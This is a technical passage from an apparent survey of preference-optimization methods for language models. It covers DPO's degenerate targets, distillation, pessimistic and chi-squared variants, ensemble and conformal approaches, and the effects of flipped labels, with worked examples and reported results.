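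The theorem describes what the loss permits, but training may produce a different result. If the five responses have independent scores that start out equal, gradient descent raises the scores of a and c, lowers those of b and d by the same amount, and leaves e's score unchanged. By the time a is 1,000 times as likely as b, a and c each have a probability of 0.49, and e has fallen below 0.02. Probability moves to e only if something else moves it there, and the shared parameters in a language model can do that.

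Fisch and colleagues also say that β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but can't change the policy that training eventually reaches. With free scores and a learning rate of 0.01, making response a 1,000 times as likely as response b takes about 8,400 steps at β = 0.1 and 50,000 at β = 1. At β = 10 it takes about 5 × 10²⁹ steps, far more than any real run could complete.

### How the preferred response loses probability

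Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model to show how shared parameters can make the preferred response less likely. The model draws every word independently from the same distribution. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "sky", "looks", "blue" and "grey", all responses have four words, and all words start out equally likely. An annotator prefers "the sky looks blue" to "the sky looks grey".

The two responses differ in one word, so DPO raises the score of "blue", lowers that of "grey" and leaves the scores of the other three words unchanged. But because the word probabilities must sum to one, "the", "sky" and "looks" become less likely as "blue" becomes more likely, even though the preferred response also contains them.

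| Gap h | "the sky looks blue" | "the sky looks grey" | "blue blue blue blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 0.0000002 | 0.57 |

At a gap of 6, the preferred response is about 400 times as likely as the rejected one, as DPO is designed to achieve. But the preferred response is also 23 times less likely than it was before training, and more than half of the probability has moved to a string of blues.

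Fisch and colleagues prove that, for any pair of equally long responses in this model, an upper limit on the preferred response's probability never rises during training. The probability itself can rise for a while, as it does in the table. They also prove that the response made up entirely of the preferred response's most distinctive word gains probability relative to the preferred response. This degeneration happens fastest when the two responses are similar. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because similar pairs may degenerate before the model has learned much from dissimilar ones.

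A real language model takes the preceding words into account, so making "blue" more likely after "the sky looks" doesn't necessarily make it more likely everywhere. Training on one pair still affects other responses. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step on one pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but it also made responses with a similar meaning more likely. The paper suggests that this effect on other responses, added up over many pairs, may be why preferred responses lose probability.

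If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the probability moves to responses outside the data. According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), responses that already had high probability under the model are especially prone to gain. The fall also tends to continue once it has begun. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. Under a modified loss, which regularizes a chosen response more strongly as its probability falls, the figure was 4.21%.

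A fall in the probability of the chosen responses isn't always a sign of damage. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that some decline is inevitable. If the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy, the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative once training changes the policy. The chosen responses can avoid the decline only if the rejected ones fall by more. A prompt may have thousands of good answers, and a model is no worse for shifting probability from one to another.

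### Copying a reward model's scores

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose is reward-model distillation. They train an ordinary reward model on the comparisons, score both responses in every pair once, and then train the policy to minimize

loss = average of (βh(y, y′) − (r(y) − r(y′)))².

The target gap is h = (r(y) − r(y′))/β. A reward model gives each response a finite score, so the gap is finite and the losing response keeps some probability. The policy never has to generate text during training, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places the older methods in the same framework, where DPO corresponds to an infinite score difference for every pair and IPO to a difference of 1/2. Distillation allows the difference to vary from pair to pair.

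The accuracy of the score difference depends on the reward model, which has usually been trained on the same labels. In the earlier two-response example, a single label led to a difference of 5.9. At β = 0.1, distilling that score gives a target gap of 59, or odds of about 4 × 10²⁵ to one. This target is useless, although a larger β would reduce it because it is finite. The score is finite only because something stopped the reward model from fitting its labels perfectly.

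Reward models may memorize labels more slowly than policies do. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a reward model and a policy on randomly flipped labels, using the same underlying network and optimizer settings. The policy memorized the labels completely, while the reward model did no better than chance. They attribute this to the reward model's output layer, which reduces a whole response to one number, whereas a policy adds up a log-probability for each token. Reward models can still memorize comparisons, as those of Verhoeven and colleagues did.

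Distillation on the original pairs also leaves the probability of the fifth response, e, undetermined. Suppose the reward model gives a difference of 1.39 for both pairs, and β = 1. A policy that assigns probability 0.4 to each of a and c, 0.1 to each of b and d, and 0 to e fits these differences perfectly. So does a policy that assigns 0.0004 to each of a and c, 0.0001 to each of b and d, and 0.999 to e. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation leads to the same target policy as RLHF if the training pairs cover every possible response. Because distillation needs no labels at this stage, a developer can add pairs that include e. The probability of e then depends on the reward model's estimate for it, although no annotator has seen e.

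*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the missing constraint to an oversimplified regularizer in DPO. The full regularizer would also fix the probability ratios of responses that nobody compared, but it sums over all possible responses, so the paper approximates it.

### Reversing the KL penalty

Fisch and colleagues add a second safeguard, the penalty γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π). It averages log(π_ref/π) over responses sampled from the reference policy, so it grows without limit as the probability of any of those responses under π approaches zero. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), has an upper bound.

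In the five-response example, even a very small γ determines the probability of e. Of all the policies that fit the two score differences, the penalty selects the one that assigns 0.32 each to a and c, 0.08 each to b and d, and 0.2 to e. So e, which appears in no comparison, keeps its reference probability.

The penalty also gives ordinary DPO a finite solution, without a reward model. At β = 1 in this example, that solution equals the one from Glickman's pseudo-games with δ = 0.4γ. For γ = 0.01, the largest value in Fisch and colleagues' experiments, the target gap is 5.5.

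They call the method pessimistic because, like the earlier method of Zhu and colleagues, it guards against the worst case in a set of plausible reward models, here the model under which a policy improves least on the reference policy. According to their theorem, the best worst-case policy is optimal for one of the reward models, the one whose optimal policy lies closest to the reference policy. The proof swaps a maximum and a minimum, which works only if the set also contains all weighted averages of the reward models. Suppose the set contains only two reward models, one scoring response A a point above response B and the other a point below, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. The best worst-case policy is then the reference policy itself, which is optimal for neither model. In practice, their algorithm matches whichever reward model fits the policy best on each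 batch and adds the reversed penalty.

Pessimistic DPO has one advantage over IPO. If a beats b and b beats c, IPO puts a gap of 1/β between a and c. If a then beats c as well, the gap shrinks to 2/(3β), even though the new result is further evidence that a is better than c. The extra comparison made no visible difference under pessimistic DPO in Fisch and colleagues' simulations.

### Thirty thousand pairs of summaries

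To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabeled all the pairs with it, so that they could later score any summary by the same standard. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. All policies and reward models started from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained the reward models for about six epochs instead of the usual one.

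All the methods improved on the starting model at every level of length bias. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO in average oracle reward, with p-values below 0.01, and an ensemble of five reward models did particularly well. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best and again beat DPO and IPO significantly. Pessimistic DPO without a reward model showed no advantage over distillation, but the reversed penalty reduced the fall in probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

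This is mainly evidence about biased data. The researchers knew the bias concerned length, and trained the five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. When the training data favored short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models with the opposite bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model brought no gain. A developer who doesn't know which feature is misleading can't build the successful ensemble this way.

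On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the differences between methods were small. With a Gemini model as judge, the win rate against the starting model was 64.2% for DPO, 65.6% for single-model distillation and 65.8% for the ensemble. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won and lost 48.2% each. If infinite targets were seriously harming DPO in this run, distillation should have helped more. Fisch and colleagues used validation data to choose β and the best checkpoint for every method, which may have prevented much of the harm.

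### A dispute about near ties

Later in 2024, Nath, Jung and colleagues argued in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that distillation fails in the same way as DPO on pairs where people are almost evenly divided. They start from the correct condition that βh equals the score difference, but then take h to be infinite because it is infinite under DPO. Under distillation, the scores determine h, so an infinite h would require infinite scores, and the lemma assumes finite ones. For an exact tie, an accurate reward model gives a score difference of zero, so the target gap is also zero.

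A weaker version of the worry is justified, because a reward model that has memorized the single label on a tied pair passes its false certainty on to the policy through distillation. Near ties are common. In about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs that Nath and colleagues examined, both responses had the same score.

Their alternative trains the language model to predict a reward model's score differences through an extra output, and adds a preference loss that gives more weight to pairs where the model's prediction is uncertain. With GPT-4o as the judge of news summaries, it beat ensemble distillation 78% of the time and DPO 81%. Its win rate against ensemble distillation was similar on training pairs with low annotator confidence and similar wording (79%) and on clear pairs (81%), so the results don't show that near ties were the reason for its advantage. The methods were much closer when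 the judge compared each with human-written summaries, which won 53% of the time against the new method, 54% against ensemble distillation and 59% against DPO.

### Tests with known scores

Nvidia was already using score matching in production by then. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) criticizes DPO for widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses regardless of how much better the chosen one is, and so "unlearning" good responses that were rejected. The final model went through three rounds of training with a method that matches score differences instead.

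Sun and colleagues, also at Nvidia, later compared several losses on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used a large reward model as the true judge and gave the distillation losses its actual scores. Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a reward model learned from the training labels. The table gives win rates in percent. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because Sun and colleagues measured win rates against the starting model, while Zhang and colleagues averaged the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

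| Training loss | Sun and colleagues, 8B | Sun and colleagues, 70B | Zhang and colleagues, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 | 63.3 |
| Squared loss on score differences | 63.3 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| KL loss on preference probabilities | 69.1 | 78.7 | 68.0 |

The KL loss turns the score difference into a probability and uses it as a soft label in the DPO loss. It has the same target gap as the squared loss but penalizes errors differently. If the target for βh is 7 and the policy reaches 5, the squared loss is 4 but the KL loss is only 0.004, because both values correspond to probabilities near 1. If the target is 1 and the policy is at −1, the squared loss is again 4, but the KL loss is 0.46. Much of the squared loss may therefore come from errors in the exact size of large gaps, where the policy already ranks the two responses correctly.

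The two teams disagree on whether soft labels improve on DPO, perhaps because their data differed. Sun and colleagues paired the response the judge rated best of several with a random one, so DPO had no incorrect labels to overfit. Zhang and colleagues labeled their pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. If they drew the labels at random from its probabilities, as their description suggests, some labels favored the lower-scoring response, and a reward model could average these out. They also mixed the soft labels with the original ones, and every mixture they tried beat the original labels alone. Results were worse when the soft labels came from a DPO-trained policy instead of the reward model.

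Sun and colleagues also tested a poor reward model, which they trained on the preference data and used to score new responses as the policy wrote them. With the KL loss, the 70B model's win rate was 52.9%, compared with 85.7% when the scores came from the true judge. During training, the learned scores, which were all finite, kept rising while the true scores fell.

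## More possible responses than the data can cover

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a language model can write 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 300 tokens. A dataset of 40,000 pairs contains at most 80,000 responses. If developers collected a hundred labels on every pair, they would know p* fairly well for those pairs but would still have no labels on any other response.

The trained model also gives all the other responses a probability. It has to extrapolate to them through its shared parameters, and the labels may not show whether it does so correctly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where this leads DPO to favor a bad response that nobody compared, and proposes a stronger penalty to prevent it.

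### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses and annotators make 1,000 comparisons between them, with both responses in each pair drawn independently from the reference policy.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

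The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π.

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy, 2 for a policy that always gives response a, and 2,000 for one that always gives b. A larger value means worse coverage. The 1,000 comparisons contain 2,000 draws, so b appears only once on average, and no method can reliably learn that it is the best response. But a appears about 1,000 times, so a good method should at least do about as well as always giving a.

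A guarantee based on single-policy coverage provides this, because the amount of data it requires depends only on the coefficient of the policy we want to match, which is 2 here. With a guarantee based on all-policy coverage, the amount depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model can represent, which may be as high as 2,000. Huang and colleagues say that guarantees for DPO are of this weaker kind.

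### A reward that the data cannot check

Suppose the model can represent only the two reward functions in the table. With probability about e⁻², or 14%, neither b nor c appears in the data. Both functions then predict the same results for every observed pair, so they fit the labels equally well. Huang and colleagues assume that the model learns the wrong one in this case. The failure doesn't depend on this assumption, because in about another 10% of datasets, exactly one comparison includes b or c, and its label favors the wrong function.

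The table gives the true average reward of the policy trained on the wrong function, and its probability of giving the worthless response c. A policy that always gives a would earn 0.5. The last two columns are for chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), the method Huang and colleagues propose.

| β | DPO, probability of c | DPO, true reward | χPO, probability of c | χPO, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
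| 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.28 |

At β = 0.03, the model trained with DPO nearly always gives c. The data contain only a and d, and the probabilities of both fall. With n comparisons and a reference probability of 1/(2n) for each of b and c, this failure occurs when β is at most 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 here.

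A β of 0.15 mostly solves the problem for this prompt, and DPO does better than χPO there. To show the drawback of a β this large, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, where response a has a reward of only 0.05 and the others have 0. At β = 0.15, that difference is too small to move the policy far, and DPO produces response a only 58% of the time, up from 50% under the reference policy. A smaller β would raise that percentage but bring back the problem on the first prompt.

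If we choose the best β for each method and average over both prompts, DPO loses 0.025 of reward compared with always giving a, and χPO loses 0.007. In the version of the problem with a million comparisons, DPO loses 0.006 and χPO loses 0.00003. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss in this construction can shrink no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

Adding the reversed KL penalty of Fisch and colleagues doesn't help. The policies for the two reward functions are identical except that b and c are exchanged, and the reference policy gives b and c the same probability, so both policies receive the same penalty.

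### Changing DPO's link function

To derive χPO, let z(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), and penalize the policy by β times the average of f(z) over responses from the reference policy, for some convex function f. Moving a little probability from y′ to y changes the average reward in proportion to r(y) − r(y′), and the penalty in proportion to β(f′(z(y)) − f′(z(y′))). At the best policy the two changes are equal, so

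r(y) − r(y′) = β(f′(z(y)) − f′(z(y′))).

For the KL penalty, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1. The right-hand side is then βh, which gives DPO. For the chi-squared penalty, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 and f′(z) = z − 1. This slope is finite at z = 0, so the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation no longer holds for them. Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, and the combined slope is, up to a constant,

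φ(z) = z + log z.

This is the link function, which turns probability ratios into rewards. DPO uses log z alone. The χPO loss is

loss = −average of log σ(clip[β(φ(z(y_w)) − φ(z(y_l)))]),

where the clip limits the implied reward difference to between −2R and 2R, and R is the largest reward thought possible.

The chi-squared term alone doesn't make the target for a single label finite, because log z has no lower limit. As in pessimistic reward estimation, the target is finite because of a chosen bound, which here is R.

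The new term mainly limits large increases in a response's probability. When z is 1,000, log z is 6.9 but φ(z) is 1,007. Suppose a very rare response has an estimated reward of 1, all others have 0, and β is 0.1. Under the KL penalty alone, that response can become 22,000 times as likely as before, but the combined penalty limits the increase to a factor of about 9.

Using the chi-squared divergence to restrain the policy works well because this divergence measures how far errors in the estimated rewards can grow. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a policy π is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, where C(π) is 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. If the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.14 for the policy that always gives a. For the policy that always gives b, the limit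 is 4.5, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. KL grows too slowly to reflect this difference.

### What the guarantee requires

With a well-chosen β, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, χPO falls short of any given policy π* by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C(π*) log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and V bounds the reward differences they imply. The proof assumes that:

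- both responses in each pair come from the reference policy;
- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R;
- the model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.

The best β depends on C(π*), which is unknown, and choosing β without it means that C(π*) is squared in the formula. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general preferences, so the Bradley–Terry assumption is essential.

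The bound is far too loose for a language model, even though the number of possible responses doesn't appear in the formula. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so log|Π| could be 11 billion. Even if R, V, C(π*) and the omitted constant all equal 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would take about 60 trillion comparisons. Counting every setting probably overstates the network's effective complexity, but the coverage coefficient C(π*) can also be very large because it multiplies from token to token. If each token of a 300-token response contributes a factor of 1.05, C(π*) is about 2.3 million.

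The experiments are more encouraging. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 92,900 comparisons of summaries, and GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
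| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The two methods' best results are nearly the same, but χPO does much less damage when β is too small or training lasts too long. It still got worse by the fourth epoch at β = 0.05. χPO also had two extra parameters, which the researchers tuned with a small grid search. Judging by the listed settings, five of the six χPO results used the fourth root of z instead of z in the link function. That gives a weaker penalty than chi-squared, so χPO's success isn't direct evidence for the version in the theorem.

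### When the data come from other models

Developers often train on responses from models other than their own, as with the UltraFeedback dataset. The reference policy then can't be used to tell which responses the data cover. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-response test in which the best response made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference policy. χPO treated that response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response.

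The PEPO method uses disagreement between models to detect uncertainty. It divides the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then adjusts the policies to a common scale and gives each response a final probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns it.

In the earlier example with five equally likely responses, suppose one part contains the label for a over b and the other the label for c over d. With free scores, each policy favors only the winner in its own part. Taking the minimum gives a, c and the uncompared response e equal probabilities approaching one third, while b and d approach zero. A single label can therefore still eliminate the rejected response, but it can't raise the chosen one above responses that nobody compared.

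Each policy's loss also includes a shift meant to make its estimates more conservative. The theoretical formula for this shift has no finite value when all labels on a pair agree. The experiments use a constant shift of 0.1, but the target for a single label is still infinite.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's shortfall is at most of the order of

√(C(π*) e^R |X| |A|²/n),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible responses. The bound doesn't require knowledge of the data distribution or of C(π*), but the proof applies only when every response to every prompt has its own entry in a table. For the 300-token responses above, |A|² is 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the bound says nothing about a language model. The theorem would also require an ensemble of about 24,000 policies, and the experiments use two to four. Extending the result to general policy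 classes is an open problem, which Barla and colleagues consider the most important one their work raises.

The PEPO experiments used UltraFeedback for training and measured win rates against the starting model on 805 prompts, with a 70B Llama model as the judge. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of the time with an 8B Llama model, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an added supervised loss. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's leveled off once the ensemble was large enough. All these runs used one random seed.

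These results come from taking the minimum probability across the models for each token, because sampling whole responses by the exact rule took about 80 hours on the test prompts, compared with just over one hour for the token-level method. Part of the gain may come from combining several models rather than from pessimism, since a variant that used the average probability minus only 0.1 standard deviations, which is close to a plain average, had a higher win rate than the token-level method.

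### Limiting confidence by calibration

Liu, Xu and colleagues (November 2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, proposed checking a model's confidence on labels it hasn't trained on. They train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the labeled data. On a separate calibration set, they measure the probability of each actual label under the pilot and choose a threshold that a share 1 − γ of the labels meet. For a new pair, the prediction set contains every outcome whose probability meets the threshold, which may be "y wins", "y′ wins", both or neither. This technique, called conformal prediction, ensures that the actual outcome falls outside its set with probability at most γ on average, even if the pilot is poor.

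The average also limits how often the chance of a miss can be high. It can exceed γ/α for at most a share α of pairs. If the set contains only "y wins", the method therefore assumes that p* is at least 1 − γ/α, and trains for the worst case. The resulting target is

βh = log((α − γ)/γ).

For α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, this is again 1.39, which corresponds to a soft label of 0.8. If the set contains both outcomes or neither, the target is zero. The final policy trains on pairs without labels, so no single label can create an infinite target. An overconfident pilot makes some large errors on the calibration set, which raises the threshold and puts both outcomes in more sets. The finite target comes from the held-out labels and the chosen values of α and γ.

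In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rankings of six responses. The final policy predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. Its prediction sets were 2.78% smaller on average, but they still contained 372 of the 720 possible rankings. A reward model scored its responses only slightly higher than DPO's.

A smaller experiment tested overfitting more directly, using a 0.5B Qwen model and human comparisons with a fifth of the training labels flipped. Between the fourth and eighth epochs, DPO's loss on clean test labels rose from 0.682 to 0.734, and its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%. The conformal method's loss stayed at 0.679 and its accuracy at about 57.4%. Neither method learned much from these data, since always predicting a probability of 1/2 would give a loss of 0.693.

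The method's bound on the shortfall is a constant times C_comp/(2β), multiplied by the sum of three terms:

- an approximation error, which is zero if the model can represent the best policy;
- a conformal term, which includes the share of pairs whose prediction set doesn't single out a winner;
- a sampling error of (d + log(2/δ))/m for m unlabeled pairs, where d measures the complexity of the policy class.

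C_comp is a coverage coefficient that compares errors on the policies' responses with errors on the training pairs. The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the bound, but the constant is at least 27,000 even if no two rewards differ by more than 1. With the settings of the overfitting experiment (α = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.1), the conformal term is at least 0.136, even if every prediction set singles out a winner. The bound then exceeds 18,000 times C_comp, although the actual shortfall could not be much more than 1. Adding unlabeled pairs shrinks only the sampling error. Liu and colleagues also prove that in some problems the policy itself stays biased however many unlabeled pairs it trains on.

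## Training on flipped labels

Liu and colleagues deliberately flipped a fifth of their training labels, so they knew which labels were wrong. Researchers often do this because a single label on a real pair could be either a mistake or a minority opinion. Flips make the usual problem of single labels more harmful, because a model that fits every label will become certain of the worse response wherever the label is a mistake.

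### A controlled test from 2024

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 50%. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the model and grouped them at random into four pairs. A "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, ranked the responses in each pair and later judged the results. A label counted as wrong if it contradicted that ranking.

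They produced wrong labels in three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley–Terry model, after dividing the gold reward difference by a temperature γ.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each gold score before comparing the two, much as an inaccurate reward model would.

They then trained with DPO at β = 0.5 and measured how often the new model beat the one they had started from. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points lowered it by 20 to 30. The trained model won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, and dropped below half at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at any given rate. This is a little surprising, since stochastic and Gaussian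 noise mostly flip close pairs, where the wrong choice matters less.

A rough calculation gives a similar shape. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, each wrong label cancels a correct one, so the labels' average lean toward the better response is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, while the sampling error stays about the same. A dataset of n labels is then worth about (1 − 2ε)²n correct ones. This is 64% of n at a flip rate of 10%, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%, so each equal increase in the flip rate removes a larger fraction of the remaining value.

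Gao and colleagues also tried three remedies. Increasing β generally did not help, and in some settings it made results worse. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly made results worse. The third remedy was to keep only pairs where the gold model gave its preferred response a probability above some threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, where wrong labels cluster in close pairs. It did not help with random flips, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data.

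Filtering will likely help developers less than these results suggest, because the confidence scores came from the same gold model that defined the right answers. A developer with that model could correct every label instead.

### What the 20–40% figure measures

According to the same paper, 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in practice are noisy. Gao and colleagues based this range on previously published rates at which labels disagree with some reference, such as the choices of domain experts. For crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the rate was 19% to 37%. For AI judges it ranged from 15% to about 41% across several datasets, and for reward models from 21% to 37%.

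Annotators can disagree without either of them making a mistake. If 80% of people prefer y and nobody mislabels, two randomly chosen people disagree 32% of the time, and a reward model that always picks the majority's choice disagrees with 20% of the labels. The disagreement rate also includes the reference annotator's mistakes. If everybody had the same opinion and two annotators were equally careless, a disagreement rate of 20–40% would mean that each mislabels only 11–28% of the time.

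At γ = 1, the study's stochastic noise is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which describes a population of annotators who differ in their opinions but make no mistakes. Interpolating between the listed settings suggests that their labels would contradict the gold ranking in about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs. If the gold rewards are on the right scale, differences of opinion alone could therefore produce a noise rate between 20% and 30%.

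### Two corrections for a known flip rate

Suppose a developer does know ε. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023, which replaces the label 1 with the soft label 1 − ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

The target for a single label is then

h = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β.

At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this target is about 22, compared with 5 for IPO. The two targets would be equal at ε = 0.38.

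For one label, this gives the same soft label as Glickman's pseudo-games when

ε = δ/(1 + 2δ).

When a pair has one label, a flip rate of 0.1 corresponds to δ = 1/8. The methods differ when a pair has more than one label, because conservative DPO smooths each label separately and so adds pseudo-games for every label. After 80 wins in 100 games, Glickman's estimate with δ = 1/8 is still 0.80, but conservative DPO at ε = 0.1 gives 0.74. Conservative DPO also gives 0.9 after five straight wins, the same as after one.

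Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing biases the loss. Their robust DPO subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh)]/(1 − 2ε).

The robust loss removes the bias because, averaged over random flips, it equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. Suppose L(h) is the DPO loss on the correct label and L(−h) is the loss on its opposite. The developer sees the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the flipped one with probability ε. In the average of the robust loss over these two cases, L(h) has the coefficient ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, and the terms in L(−h) cancel.

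For one label on an isolated pair, however, the ordinary loss on the correct label already has its minimum at infinity, and the correction makes matters worse. As h grows, −log σ(βh) approaches zero and log σ(−βh) approaches −βh, so the robust loss approaches

−εβh/(1 − 2ε).

The robust loss falls without limit as the score gap widens, whereas DPO's loss can't go below zero. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the weight on each label's gradient is DPO's weight plus a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε). This constant remains even after the model has fitted the label, so training keeps widening the gap. In the earlier example of a reward model trained on one label, the robust loss at ε = 0.1 would produce a score gap of 47 instead of 5.9. If the label were wrong, the gap would grow just as fast in the wrong direction.

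Robust DPO amounts to using a soft label of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1 the label is 1.125, which no probability can match because it is above 1.

The result is different if the network pools many similar pairs. If p* = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, 74% of the labels favor y. The table gives the target for βh for these values.

| Loss | One label for y | Many pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 1.05 |
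| Conservative DPO | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| Robust DPO | infinite | 1.39 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Without flips, DPO's pooled target would be 1.39, and robust DPO recovers exactly this value. Flips pull the pooled share toward one half, and conservative DPO pulls it further. Robust DPO is therefore the better correction for a pool, although conservative DPO is better for an isolated pair. Robust DPO can still fail on a pool if everyone prefers y. About 90% of the labels then favor y after the flips, and the soft label exceeds 1 again whenever chance raises that share above 90%.

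Under the flip model, a single label has probability (1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh). This keeps rising with h toward 1 − ε, so no finite h maximizes it. Conservative DPO has a finite target because it minimizes an upper bound on the exact loss.

### What the guarantee assumes

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO's estimation error is at most of the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

for a policy with d parameters and n comparisons, leaving out factors that depend on β and on the size of the scores. A flip rate of 10% multiplies this error by 1.25, 30% by 2.5 and 40% by 5. To reach the same accuracy as with clean labels, the method needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%. This is the same factor as in the rough calculation above.

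The guarantee holds even though the loss has no lower limit, because the theorem assumes bounds on the length of the parameter vector and on every score, so training can't lower the loss indefinitely. As with pessimistic reward estimation, someone has to choose these bounds. The omitted factors grow exponentially with the bound on the scores.

The version that bounds the policy's shortfall in reward requires the model to be log-linear, meaning that its scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and the reference policy's responses to vary in every direction of the feature space. For a neural policy, part of the error bound remains no matter how large n is. The flip rate must also be known. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, but the validation labels contain flips as well.

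### The corrections in practice

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. They took the true rewards from a sentiment classifier and flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs.

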